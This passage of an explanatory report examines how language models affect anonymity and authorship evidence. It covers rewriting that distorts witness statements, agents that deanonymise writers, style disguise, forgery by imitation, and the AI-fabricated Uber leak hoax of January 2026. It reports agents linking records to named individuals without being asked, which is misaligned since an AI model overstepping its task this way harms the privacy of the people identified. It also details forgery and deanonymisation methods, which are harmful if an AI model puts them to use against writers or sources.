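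He measured the changes with 13 markers. Two are the share of function words in a text and the share made up by the text's own 50 most frequent words. Five describe vocabulary, including average word length and several measures of how varied the words are. Three cover sentence length, commas and dashes. The last three count contractions, first-person pronouns and words for emotions.

All three models shifted each of the 13 markers in the same direction. When told to improve the story, they cut contractions by 31 percent on average, first-person pronouns by 9 percent and the share of function words by 8 percent. Commas rose by 67 percent. Dashes appeared in 26 percent of the original stories and 72 percent of the rewrites. The rewrites also used longer and more varied words, and more words for emotions. The models differed mainly in how much they changed the stories, with GPT-5.4 changing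 them least and Gemini most.

Asking the models simply to "rewrite" the story made little difference. Asking them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone made the average change 32 percent smaller, but it was still close to what statisticians conventionally call a large effect. This instruction limited what the models added more than what they removed, cutting the increase in emotion words by roughly half but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 percent.

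Telling Claude to preserve the author's voice sometimes backfired. One writer said they became worried after noticing a stranger's alarming username, and Claude rewrote this as "Something inside me shifted." In a witness statement, that change would add a claim about the witness's state of mind that the witness never made.

The rewrites also moved from recounting events to reflecting on them. They had fewer clauses built on verbs of action or perception, such as "I saw", and more phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize". They also used fewer causal words, such as "because", and more abstract nouns, such as "situation". These shifts were moderate. When told to preserve the writer's voice, the models used almost as many action and perception clauses as the originals, but they still added hindsight and removed stated causes.

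This matters to lawyers and investigators, who need to know what a witness saw at the time and what the witness worked out later. Van Nuenen used software that compares whole texts to check that the rewrites stayed close to the originals in overall meaning, but such a check could easily miss a single observation that had become a conclusion. He did not test whether human readers notice the changes.

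A witness could edit an AI draft to restore their own voice, but people seem to overestimate how well they do this. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until they sounded like themselves. Measured by LUAR, the editing moved each draft towards that person's own style, but the edited texts were still closer to the AI's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. They also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than the editor's own unaided writing. Yet the participants considered them just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. A witness could therefore sincerely declare that a statement is in their own words when most of the phrasing came from a model.

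Van Nuenen also tested whether software could match each rewrite to its original story. For every rewrite, the program looked for the most similar of the 300 originals, using average word length and statistics about character sequences. It picked the right one for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 percent for random guessing. The statistics were crude, and the experiment did not test authorship attribution, which would need several texts by each person. A human reader could have matched many of the pairs immediately. For example, one speaker introduced themselves as both chief financial officer and chief actuary of a named health plan. Gemini removed the speaker's "gonna" but kept both job titles and the employer's name.

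### Facts and interests that still identify a writer

That health executive would be easy to find without any stylometry. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether an AI agent could use such facts to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The agent worked from summaries of what the users' posts revealed, such as career history and interests, with names and links removed. It did not work from the posts themselves, so style can have helped very little. It named the right person in 226 cases, or 67 percent, and the wrong person in 25. In nearly all the others it gave no name.

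Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, and it apparently identified nine. They had to judge those matches by hand and say they cannot be certain of them. In a larger test of linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, their method found 45.1 percent of the true matches, and 99 percent of its answers were correct. An older technique that did not use language models found 0.1 percent of the true matches.

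These people were easier to find than a careful leaker would be. They had publicly linked their Hacker News accounts to their real names, which people in hiding do not do, and the researchers needed those links to check the answers. On the harder task of matching Reddit users across different film forums, the method found only 2.8 percent of the true matches at the same level of accuracy.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the success rate may not carry over to more cautious people but that the rate of false accusations should. Even if they are right, a lower success rate would make the accusations less trustworthy. If the agent made the same 25 mistakes on 338 cautious writers and correctly identified only 25 of them, half of its accusations would be false.

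Facts can identify people even when there is no prose to analyse. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a version of a well-known privacy problem in which the only evidence is a person's anonymous film ratings on Netflix. Given very few ratings, the agents identified 79.2 percent of the people, compared with 56.0 percent for a conventional matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to a named individual without being asked.

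A source can leave out a job title, but the substance of a complaint is harder to remove. If a memo describes a meeting that six people attended, the employer has a list of six names without analyzing the writing. Rewriting the memo does not make that list longer unless the source leaves out the meeting, which may be the strongest part of the complaint.

The newest models combine this kind of inference with a memory of how people write. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 confidential reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, one at a time, and asked who had written each. With no list of candidates, no writing samples and no web access, it named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time. For a sample of the reviews, the researchers also gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, and its accuracy rose to 76 percent.

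The model could identify reviewers only if it had learned about them in training. Desai and colleagues asked it to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name. It identified the writers of 76 percent of the reviews by people it rated most familiar, and none of those by people it rated as unfamiliar. Most employees have published little, so a stranger with a chatbot probably couldn't identify them from a memo, but their employer could give a model their emails for comparison.

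A model's guess can also endanger people around the writer. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper recounts that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It failed to identify friends of hers who had little public writing, but several of its wrong guesses were other members of the same circle. Piper thinks friends pick up each other's writing habits. If colleagues do too, a model asked who wrote an anonymous complaint might wrongly name a teammate who has a blog.

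### Disguising style to protect a source

Piper mentions AI rewriting as a possible defence, without enthusiasm. How much it helps depends partly on whether anyone already suspects the writer. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* introduced an automated agent for identifying authors and tested ways to defeat it. The researchers had a language model paraphrase news articles. When the agent had to search for the author without a suspect, its top three guesses included the right name for 15.6 percent of the original articles and 3.5 percent of the paraphrased ones.

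Paraphrasing did little to hide the author when the agent already had a suspect and up to 500 of that person's articles. It lowered the agent's score from 0.827 to 0.762, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A more targeted rewrite, in which the rewriting model received a list of the features that had identified the author, lowered the score to 0.561, which is close to guessing. A source who only asks a chatbot to rephrase a memo has no such list, and the employer may already have a suspect.

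Desai and colleagues also tested paraphrasing, with an explicit instruction to make the author's style harder to identify. On private peer reviews from six researchers, it lowered the success rate of two strong models from about 41 to about 15 percent. It had less effect on Reddit comments, where Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 16.8 to 10.4 percent, and on research papers, where the topic already rules out many possible authors and the rate fell only from 34.7 to 31.4 percent. Paraphrasing gave famous authors little protection. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus rated very familiar, it attributed 32 correctly before paraphrasing and 27 or 28 afterwards. The researchers did not test their strongest model, Fable 5.2, on the paraphrased texts.

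Averages like these can also mislead an individual. Shokri (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, found that paraphrasing hid some writers well and others poorly, with fewer in between. A source can't easily find out which group they are in before sending the document.

People can also disguise their writing by hand. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) repeated a well-known 2012 test in which volunteers wrote short essays while trying to hide their style, and added a control group, which the original lacked. With ten candidates, the software identified only 37 percent of the control group's undisguised essays. The essays were on a different subject from the earlier writing the software had learned from, which in itself makes attribution harder. Accuracy fell to 14 percent when people deliberately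 wrote differently from usual, and to 22 percent when they imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Disguise by hand therefore works, but the 2012 test exaggerated its effect. The groups were small, with 17 to 27 writers in each.

Wang and colleagues also had software translate the undisguised essays into Japanese and back, which lowered accuracy from 37 to about 24 percent. Translating through German lowered it less. Translation sometimes kept the writer's own spelling mistakes, such as "optomistic", which remained after translation through German, and one repeated misspelling could undo much of the benefit.

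Software that disguises a writer's style can also change what the document says. In one example from *TAROT*, a reviewer enjoyed a film but admitted it was a little corny. The researchers' own software dropped the criticism and praised the film's action and humour instead. In a complaint about falsified tests, a similar change could remove a caveat the source had carefully included, or add a detail the company can easily disprove. The source would need to check every sentence against the original, and in doing so might put some of their own phrasing back.

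The rewriting tool can itself expose a whistleblower. Wang and colleagues warn that sending a text to an online service is unacceptably dangerous if the whistleblower's employer or government monitors network traffic. The same applies to an online chatbot, and an AI assistant provided by the employer is worse, because the company may be able to read the original draft. A small model running offline avoids this, and the one in Malik and Awan's main test removed a great deal of style. But unlike disguising the text by hand, it needs an unmonitored computer, which Wang and colleagues point out an employee may not have.

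## An experiment on imitating a particular person's style

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie in April 2010, then spent 31 months travelling the world. The NZ Herald reported that during that time he sent updates to her family from her email account so that they would think she was enjoying the trip. He knew her passwords because he had set up an online account for her. Her sister said the family believed for nearly three years that she was alive.

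Jamie Starbuck had noticed that Debbie used a lot of semicolons and copied the habit, but he missed how she used them. Roemling and Grieve (2024) recount in *Forensic Authorship Analysis* that he used few in his own emails, while the disputed emails contained even more than Debbie's, so the count alone was hard to interpret. But the semicolons in the disputed emails had the same grammatical function as those in Jamie's emails, not Debbie's.

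Two writers could use the same number of semicolons but rarely put them in the same kind of place. To take an invented example, one writer might mostly use them to join statements that could each stand alone, as in "The hotel was full; we slept on the boat", while the other might mostly use them to separate items in a list, as in "We saw Lyon, France; Turin, Italy; and Bern, Switzerland".

An analyst who keeps looking for a feature that fits the suspect may eventually find one by chance. Grant and Grieve (2022) describe in *The Starbuck Case* how they divided the work and restricted which texts Grieve saw to reduce this bias. Police also had other evidence against Starbuck, including transfers from Debbie's bank account to his and a confession on his laptop.

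A forger who uses a language model might avoid Starbuck's mistake, because the model can reproduce patterns that the forger has never noticed. Zeng and Nini tested whether a forger with ordinary access to a chatbot could use it to imitate a particular person's style well enough to pass a forensic comparison.

### How the forgeries were made

Zeng and Nini used three collections of writing: one of Enron business emails, one of text messages and online chats, and one of tweets. From each collection they chose a text by one person and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite it in the style of other people, using samples of those people's writing. GPT-4o rewrote the same text for every target author in a collection, so differences in the results came from the imitation, not the topic. But the results for each collection depend on a single source text, which may have been unusually easy or hard to disguise.

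The researchers tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest asked GPT-4o, in one sentence, to make the text look as if it came from the person who wrote the samples. In the second, GPT-4o read the samples, wrote its own detailed instructions and then followed them. The third told it to act as a specialist in mimicking people's language and gave it a checklist that included punctuation, rare words, humour and spelling mistakes. The most elaborate, called tree-of-thoughts prompting, had GPT-4o draft three plans and vote on them, then write five versions and vote again.

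Zeng and Nini then used six authorship verification methods to compare each forgery with the target's real writing. They converted the scores into likelihood ratios and took the logarithms, so a ratio of 1 became 0. A positive value favours the claim that the target wrote the text, a negative value favours another author, and a value near zero is inconclusive.

### How LambdaG and the neural methods work

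One of the six methods, LambdaG, compares habits of grammar. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method first replaces most words that carry the subject matter with labels for their grammatical category. It leaves function words and punctuation unchanged, so "The lab had changed the results of the test" becomes roughly "the [noun] had [verb] the [noun] of the [noun]".

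The program then builds a statistical model of the named person's grammar, which estimates how likely each word, label or punctuation mark is after the ones before it. It builds 100 more models from random samples of other people's sentences, each sample containing as many sentences as the named person's. For each item in the disputed text, it calculates:

item score = average of log [ P(item | preceding items, named person) / P(item | preceding items, other people) ]

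The average is over the 100 comparison models, and the score for the whole text is the sum of its item scores. If the named person's model gives "of" a probability of 0.3 at some point in a sentence and the comparison models all give it 0.15, the ratio is 2, which favours the named person as the author. A ratio of one half on the next item would cancel this out. The total still needs calibration before it can serve as a forensic likelihood ratio.

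This approach could detect a difference like the one that exposed Starbuck, because the model accounts for what tends to come before and after a semicolon. An analyst can also highlight the words that contributed most to the score.

STAR is a neural network that, like LUAR, assigns similar lists of numbers to texts by the same person. Nobody specifies which writing habits it should use, and it is hard to tell afterwards which ones it used.

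The other four methods were LUAR itself; AdHominem, an older neural network; and two that count features. Zeng and Nini's version of n-gram tracing looks for nine-character sequences that the disputed text shares with the named person's writing. The ranking-based impostors method repeatedly checks whether the disputed text is closer to the named person's writing than to texts by other people.

These methods differ in how well they distinguish real people. Nini and colleagues found that, on 96 pairs of ordinary Enron texts, LambdaG was right 91 percent of the time, LUAR 75 percent and AdHominem 58 percent. Guessing would be right half the time. Nini helped develop LambdaG, so independent tests would be useful.

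### What the verifiers made of the forgeries

The forgeries mostly failed. In all three genres, the great majority of scores were negative, and STAR's were strongly negative. AdHominem's scores were close to zero, but it could barely tell real Enron writers apart, so its scores are weak evidence of how good the imitations were.

Elaborate prompts did not consistently work better than the single-sentence prompt. The planning and voting may have helped little because GPT-4o was choosing between its own drafts, and it may be no better at recognising a person's writing habits than at reproducing them.

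Email was the hardest genre to judge. The methods still tended to reject the forged emails, but less confidently than the forged messages and tweets. *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet* (2025), which Zeng and Nini discuss, also found that models imitated people better in news and email than in blogs and forums. Leaks and complaints are usually more like business emails than tweets, so forged ones may be harder to detect.

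Zeng and Nini compared how often each method correctly rejected forgeries and ordinary writing by the wrong person, to see whether the forgeries were harder to reject. Some methods correctly rejected a higher proportion of the forgeries than of the ordinary writing.

| Method | Does it compare the text with other people's writing? | Rejection of forgeries, compared with real texts by other people |
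|---|---|---|
| LambdaG | Yes | Slightly worse in all three genres |
| Ranking-based impostors | Yes | Slightly worse in all three genres |
| N-gram tracing | No | 40% better on email, varied elsewhere |
| AdHominem | No | Varied |
| LUAR | No | Better in all three genres, by 69% on email |
| STAR | No | Better in all three genres, and more confident |

LUAR's rejection rate was 69 percent higher for GPT-4o's forgeries than for real emails by other Enron employees, but that improvement is measured from a low baseline. Since no method can reject more than 100 percent of forgeries, LUAR can have rejected at most about 59 percent of the real emails. It must therefore have wrongly matched at least about 41 percent of them to the named person.

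### Why a forgery can be easier to reject

Zeng and Nini's explanation is that people repeat themselves more than GPT-4o does. They cut the texts to equal lengths and measured how varied the wording was in three ways: the number of different words divided by the total number of words, the size of each text after compression, which shrinks repetitive text more, and entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its different words. The forgeries were more varied than the target authors' real writing on all three measures and in all three genres.

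This explains the result for n-gram tracing well. If someone habitually writes "let me know if", the same character sequences recur in their emails. A forgery that expresses the idea differently each time contains fewer of those sequences. The explanation is less certain for LUAR and STAR, because nobody can directly see which features they use. Zeng and Nini suggest that these networks may be detecting AI-written text as well as comparing authors.

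The pattern in the table fits that suggestion. LambdaG and the impostors method test whether a text is more like the named person's writing than like other people's. A phrase that is unusual for everybody should do little to distinguish the named person from the rest. The other four methods mainly measure how close the text is to the named person's writing, so anything that makes it unlike human writing in general can also make it seem less likely to be that person's. Zeng and Nini did not test this explanation, and six methods are too few to establish it.

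The experiment also used GPT-4o's default randomness settings. A forger could change these settings to make the wording more repetitive, but repeating phrases at random would not reproduce the phrases a particular person favours.

### Studies in which imitation succeeded

Other researchers have reported much more successful imitations. Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, gave five models the first half of a student essay and asked them to continue it. Their verifier classified the continuations as being in the original author's style 99.9 percent of the time.

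That figure probably reflects the subject as well as the style. The verifier used character sequences and a neural network that responds to meaning, with topic words left in. Its training examples of a match were the first and last 500 words of the same essay. A continuation stays on the essay's subject, so it could resemble the original even if the style was different. The test shows that a model can extend a document convincingly, which would matter if somebody added false paragraphs to a genuine complaint. It is weaker evidence that a model could write a new complaint in someone's style.

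Jemama and Kumar also found that the imitations were easier for a language model to predict than human essays. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts each next word less well, averaged 29.5 for the human essays and 15.2 for the matched imitations. This is compatible with Zeng and Nini's finding that model text is more varied, because a text can use many different words and still be predictable.

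*Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin and colleagues, 2025) challenges Zeng and Nini's results more directly, using more strategic attacks designed to mislead verification systems. Its most successful impersonation attack worked 78 percent of the time, according to *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026). Verification systems that withstand simple prompts are therefore not necessarily secure against a determined forger.

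### Newer models and copied sentences

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models that were current in December 2025 and January 2026. They gave each model three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They used LUAR to measure how close the new review was in style to the examples. They counted an imitation as successful if it was closer than the threshold that best separated pairs of real reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

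Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never succeeded. As in Zeng and Nini's experiment, more detailed instructions made little difference for most models.

Gemini's apparent success at imitation came largely from copying. Under each of the two prompts, its reviews repeated about 700 sentences from the examples word for word. By comparison, Gupta and Ishihara found 58 exact matches when they compared real reviews by the same people with one another. One prompt told the models not to copy sentences or phrases, but this barely affected how much Gemini copied. Most of the other models reused phrases less than people do, which supports Zeng and Nini's account.

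An investigator could catch this kind of forgery by looking for exact repetition, as Coulthard did in the Molloy case. But this works only if the investigator has the texts that the forger copied. If someone forged a colleague's memo from private messages, it might contain repetitions that nobody else could recognise, and it would still score as a good match on LUAR.

Nearly every model was best at imitating people whose style was consistent from one review to the next. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. A compliance officer who writes every report to the same pattern might therefore be easier to imitate than a colleague whose style varies. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144, so the success rates would probably be lower for a typical reviewer.

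### What a more determined forger could do

A low success rate gives limited protection if the forger can try again. LUAR is free to download, so a forger could score many drafts and keep the best one. If each attempt had an independent 2.5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 would pass is about 72 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, because a person who is hard to imitate once is likely to be hard to imitate again. A draft that passed LUAR might also fail LambdaG, and the forger may not know which method the investigator will use. Zeng and Nini note that their experiment did not cover this kind of repeated refinement.

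Zeng and Nini did not test fine-tuning either, in which a forger trains a model further on one person's writing instead of just putting samples in the prompt. They considered it too demanding for the unskilled forger they had in mind, but acknowledge that some versions may need little data or computing power. Gupta and Ishihara also left it out, but they cite research on personalised writing tools, not forgery, in which fine-tuning worked well for producing text in an individual's style. Somebody with access to years of the target's email, such as an employer, would be best placed to try it.

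We cannot predict how good these forgeries will become from general progress in models. Mikros cites a Japanese study in which text from o1, a later OpenAI model, was closer to human writing than text from GPT-4o. If a model wrote more like people in general, verifiers would lose one of the clues that helped them reject GPT-4o's forgeries, but that alone would not give the model a particular person's habits.

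A forger may not need to fool a verifier. Starbuck's emails failed expert analysis, but by then they had deceived his wife's family for years. Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara asked human readers to judge the imitations, and both pairs warn that a text that fails a software test may still convince people. An editor who receives a forged memo will usually read it long before anyone measures its style, if anyone does.

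### When the named author is genuine

The same results raise a problem for people who did write what they signed. Suppose an engineer drafts a statement about falsified safety tests, has a chatbot polish it, and signs it. The company calls the statement a forgery, and an expert uses the verifier to compare it with the engineer's old emails. If the verifier tends to reject text that looks machine-written, it may reject the statement even though the engineer drafted it.

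This is an inference from Zeng and Nini's results, because they tested forgeries and unaided human writing but not genuine statements that a model had polished. The experiments on ordinary rewriting make the inference more plausible, although they mostly tested attribution, not verification.

The strength of a rejection as evidence of forgery depends on how often the verifier also rejects genuine statements that a chatbot has polished. Suppose, with invented figures, that it rejects 95 percent of forgeries and 10 percent of genuine statements written without help. A rejection is then 9.5 times as likely for a forgery as for an unaided genuine statement. If the verifier also rejects 80 percent of polished genuine statements, a rejection is only about 1.2 times as likely for a forgery as for a polished one, so it would be almost worthless as evidence against an engineer who admits using a chatbot.

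A writer could also exploit this weakness to disown a document. A manager who had a chatbot polish an incriminating email could later cite the verifier's rejection as proof that someone else wrote it.

An expert could reduce both risks by asking how the person prepared the document, then checking whether the verifier can still distinguish the engineer's writing from other people's after the same chatbot has polished all of it. If it can't, the expert should report that the comparison is inconclusive. LambdaG and the impostors method may be safer because they compare the text with other people's writing, but researchers would need to test them on real polished statements before a court could rely on that advantage.

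## The fabricated food delivery leak of January 2026

In January 2026 the technology journalist Casey Newton received a forged 18-page document that seemed to show Uber planning to exploit its delivery drivers. The forger only had to sound like a software engineer and a corporate research team, not like any particular person. Newton believed the document at first, and he explains what changed his mind in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

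### From the Reddit post to the deleted account

On 2 January a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large, unnamed food delivery company. Pringle (2026), in *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim that a major delivery app gives drivers*, reports that the writer claimed to be posting from a public library on a disposable laptop and signed off with "I'm drunk and I'm angry."

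The post mainly accused the company of giving every driver a hidden "desperation score". Drivers who instantly accepted badly paid orders allegedly got a high score, and the software then stopped showing them better ones. The post also alleged that the company slowed ordinary deliveries to make its paid priority service look fast, and that it charged customers a fee that paid for lobbying against drivers' unions. About 86,000 people upvoted the post, and a screenshot on X had more than 36 million views. Many readers found it believable because delivery companies had done comparable things. Newton mentions DoorDash taking drivers' tips and Uber running a secret system to evade law enforcement.

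Newton messaged the account and gave his contact details on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The source replied nine minutes later, wanting to stay anonymous and complaining that other news organisations had asked for too much personal information. When Newton said he had to verify who he was talking to, the source sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name hidden. Newton asked for more evidence, and the document arrived the next morning, Sunday 4 January.

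The source then told Newton that other reporters had the document too, and asked when he would publish. Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help him understand it. "Not really," the source answered. Newton had become suspicious, and he uploaded the badge to Google's chatbot Gemini, which can check an image for SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add to the pictures they produce. The check found the watermark. Newton told the source he needed a name and a LinkedIn profile before going further. The source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

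### The polished post and the misspelled replies

The original post's fluency misled people. Readers could take its orderly, nearly error-free writing as a sign of an articulate insider, although such writing fits poorly with the writer's claim to be drunk.

Its technical vocabulary also misled them by sounding as if it came from inside the company. In a copy of the post shared by TheReturnOfPEB, a user of a Reddit-like forum, the writer says that paying for priority delivery "changes a boolean flag in the order JSON" which the dispatch software ignores. A boolean flag is a yes-or-no marker, and JSON is a common format for passing data between programs. One reader, commenting under Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, thought the detail made sense for a company whose software consists of many small services. But programmers everywhere use these terms, so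 at most they suggested that the writer knew something about software, and a chatbot could have supplied them to someone who didn't.

A careful reader could instead have noticed a contradiction in the post's argument. TBPN Digest's *Casey Newton debunks viral Reddit hoax accusing Uber and DoorDash* (2026), a summary of Newton's interview with the talk show TBPN, reports that he did. The post said that the priority fee did nothing, but also that the company delayed everyone else's orders, which would mean that customers who paid the fee got their food sooner than those who didn't. The contradiction is only weak evidence of a hoax, since a real employee who was angry might have explained the fee just as badly.

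The source's replies on Signal helped expose the fabrication because they contained frequent errors of spelling and usage, such as "informatin" for "information", that did not appear in the post. Sceptics on Reddit independently noticed the same mismatch, because the account was also leaving comments there in much worse English than the post. Readers could see this without software or a sample of a suspect's writing, by comparing two texts that supposedly came from the same person in the same week.

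AI-text detectors, which estimate from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a text, gave conflicting results for the post. The Verge's *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026) describes running the 586-word post through several free detectors. Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram rated it as probably AI-generated, while ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it as human. The Verge also tried three general chatbots; Gemini and Claude classified it as AI-generated, and ChatGPT gave no clear answer.

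Several of the programs may respond to the same features of the text, so the five-to-two split should not be counted as five separate findings against two. A chatbot also has no record of what it has written for other people. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, attributes the discovery of the scheme to the detectors and to communications with Uber. That seems to give the detectors too much credit, because even if they had all agreed, they would have shown only that a model had worked on the wording.

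### A document that confirmed everything

The document was called "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It carried the name of an Uber "Behavioral Economics Division" and a date in October 2024, and every page was marked confidential. Most of it described the design of an AI system for calculating the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas. Newton admits it fooled him. It looked like many AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

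The contents grew more outrageous as he read on. The company was supposedly considering using Apple Watch data to find distressed drivers, who might accept lower pay, and listening through drivers' phones for crying or arguments. Newton says that in his "state of wishful thinking" this looked like a smoking gun.

The document also supported every other claim in the Reddit post, including those that had nothing to do with the score. It had a long section on evading regulators, which is strange in a paper on software design. Supporting every claim should have made the document less credible. Employees write internal reports for other purposes, so a genuine one would probably bear on only one or two of a leaker's complaints, while one written to back up the post would cover them all.

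Newton showed the document to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who pointed out various mistakes. The engineer explained that companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, and that they do not write down sinister plans for exploiting people and evading regulators. This judgment helped because the engineer knew what internal company reports look like, while Newton had been comparing the document with published AI papers, which it did resemble.

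The point about format is the stronger part of that judgment, because an insider would know the format and an outsider would easily get it wrong. The point about sinister plans is less reliable, because companies do sometimes put incriminating things in writing. A reporter who applied it strictly would throw out some of the most important genuine leaks.

### What the badge could prove

The badge misled Newton for about a day and then became the best evidence against the source. The Verge had also received a badge image, and the first version of its story, which Slashdot quotes, reported Gemini's comments on it: an Uber Eats logo where an engineer's badge should have had Uber's, slightly misaligned words, and warped colour along a border. On 5 January The Verge issued a correction and cited the SynthID check instead. That check is stronger evidence because it tests for a specific watermark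 that Google's own tools add, whereas a chatbot asked whether a picture looks fake may give reasons for saying yes even when the photo is genuine.

But the watermark alone did not prove that the badge was forged. A positive check means that Google's AI "edited or generated" the image, and a nervous employee might well use an AI editor to black out the name and face on a real badge. Such tools often redraw the whole picture even for a small change.

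Other evidence indicated that the badge was fake. Uber said that it does not issue Uber Eats-branded badges. The company had an obvious interest in discrediting the source, but former employees confirmed its statement, according to TBPN Digest. TBPN Digest also reports that an NBC News reporter later told Newton that the hoaxer had turned her work badge into an Uber Eats one with Nano Banana, a Google image tool. If that is right, it is much stronger evidence than the watermark, because it identifies the picture the forger started from.

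### Why the work once counted as evidence

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found the document highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. Now, he says, a hoaxer can generate the report in minutes and the badge in seconds.

The reasoning depended on forgery taking more work than leaking. An employee with access to the real report only had to copy it, while a forger had to write 18 plausible pages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one genuine source in five can supply a long internal document, and that one hoaxer in 500 would once have bothered to forge one. Receiving such a document would then have multiplied the odds that the source was genuine by 100. If one hoaxer in five now sends a forgery, receiving the document does not change the odds.

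The economists Galdin and Silbert found that tailored applications for freelance work lost their value as evidence in a similar way. Before language models spread, employers on Freelancer.com strongly preferred applications tailored to their job. An application one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. The preference was sensible, since tailoring reflected effort and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

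Tailored letters also became less useful to applicants who wrote their own. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site before and after that tool arrived in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, weakened by 52 percent overall. It weakened by about 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for letters written without it. Some writers in the second group may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers could not see who had written their own letters and seem to have given less weight to everyone's. They gave more weight to workers' records on the site, and the link between reputation and callbacks strengthened by 22 percent.

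If reporters react the same way, they will give a source less credit for spending a week assembling a file, and they will rely more on sources they already know. Most whistleblowers are contacting a reporter for the first time, so they have no track record with reporters.

The effort of forging documents never deterred forgers with enough at stake. Newton recalls the forged documents about George W. Bush's military service that misled the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2004, and the 2017 leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, in which Russian military intelligence mixed fakes with authentic messages. The effort mainly deterred people with little to gain, and the January hoaxer may have been one of them. Nobody has established a motive. TBPN Digest reports that Newton thought the hoaxer was most likely a bored teenager, though he also wondered whether somebody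 had tried to profit by betting on the companies' share prices.

### A genuine source with the same mismatch

An engineer who really has seen a company mistreat its drivers might have a chatbot rewrite their post because English is not their first language and they worry that the employer will recognise their style. If they then answer a reporter from their phone, in a hurry and without help, their replies could be full of mistakes even though the post is polished and everything they say is true. Several Slashdot readers made this point about the hoax itself. One argued that somebody cautious enough to post from a library might well use AI to disguise their writing.

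The mismatch therefore shows that the source produced the post and the replies in different ways. That is a good reason to ask how they wrote the post, but not to reject them as a source, because an honest person may have used a chatbot and can say so.

Some of the other warning signs are weak for the same reason. A real employee might refuse to name colleagues to protect them, or because asking them for help would expose the leak. The hoaxer vanished when Newton asked for a name, but a frightened employee might do that too. Newton reportedly came to see the nine-minute reply as an early warning, but an anxious employee might also reply that quickly.

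A genuine engineer and a hoaxer differ in the evidence they can offer beyond their prose. The engineer could have shown a badge of a kind that Uber issues, and their documents would have seemed authentic to someone who had worked at such a company. If they could not safely name a colleague, they might have reached the reporter through somebody both of them trusted, as the writer of the "lodestar" article did with the New York Times. They could also have explained the scoring system in a live conversation, giving details that the reporter could check against other employees' accounts. A hoaxer with a chatbot can type a fluent answer to almost any question, but the reporter can still check that answer against facts from elsewhere.

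The mismatch in style would also be dangerous for a genuine engineer. Trowaway_whistleblow's badly written comments were public, so a real source who hid their style in the post and then argued in the comments would give their employer samples of their ordinary writing.

### Denials and the time spent checking

Tony Xu, the chief executive of DoorDash, denied on 3 January that the post was about his company and called what it described appalling. Andrew Macdonald of Uber wrote that the post was "definitively not about us" and that he suspected somebody had made it up. Such general denials are weak evidence, since a guilty company would probably issue them too. Specific denials are stronger evidence because employees can contradict them. Pringle reports that Xu said DoorDash had never charged a driver benefit fee, and Uber's statement about its badges was similarly specific.

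DoorDash responded to the fabricated leak before anyone exposed it as a hoax. Its head of corporate affairs, Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, told Axios in *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* that the company would do the same again. She said that when a house is on fire, nobody should stand around arguing about the cause. The company also published a blog post stating its position, partly for chatbots to draw on.

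Newton thinks that no good reporter would have published a story based on one document from an unknown source, but that plenty would have taken the time to investigate it. The forger took up several reporters' time. Alex Shultz of the newsletter Hard Reset also exchanged messages with the forger and received a fake document. When Shultz pressed the forger on whether it was authentic, the forger deleted the Signal account. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that language models let fabricators produce evidence good enough to need checking on a scale not possible before. Mantzarlis added that the hours Newton spent on this story had taken time away from real leads. He assumed that it was a prank, but noted that Russian influence operations deliberately waste journalists' time in the same way.

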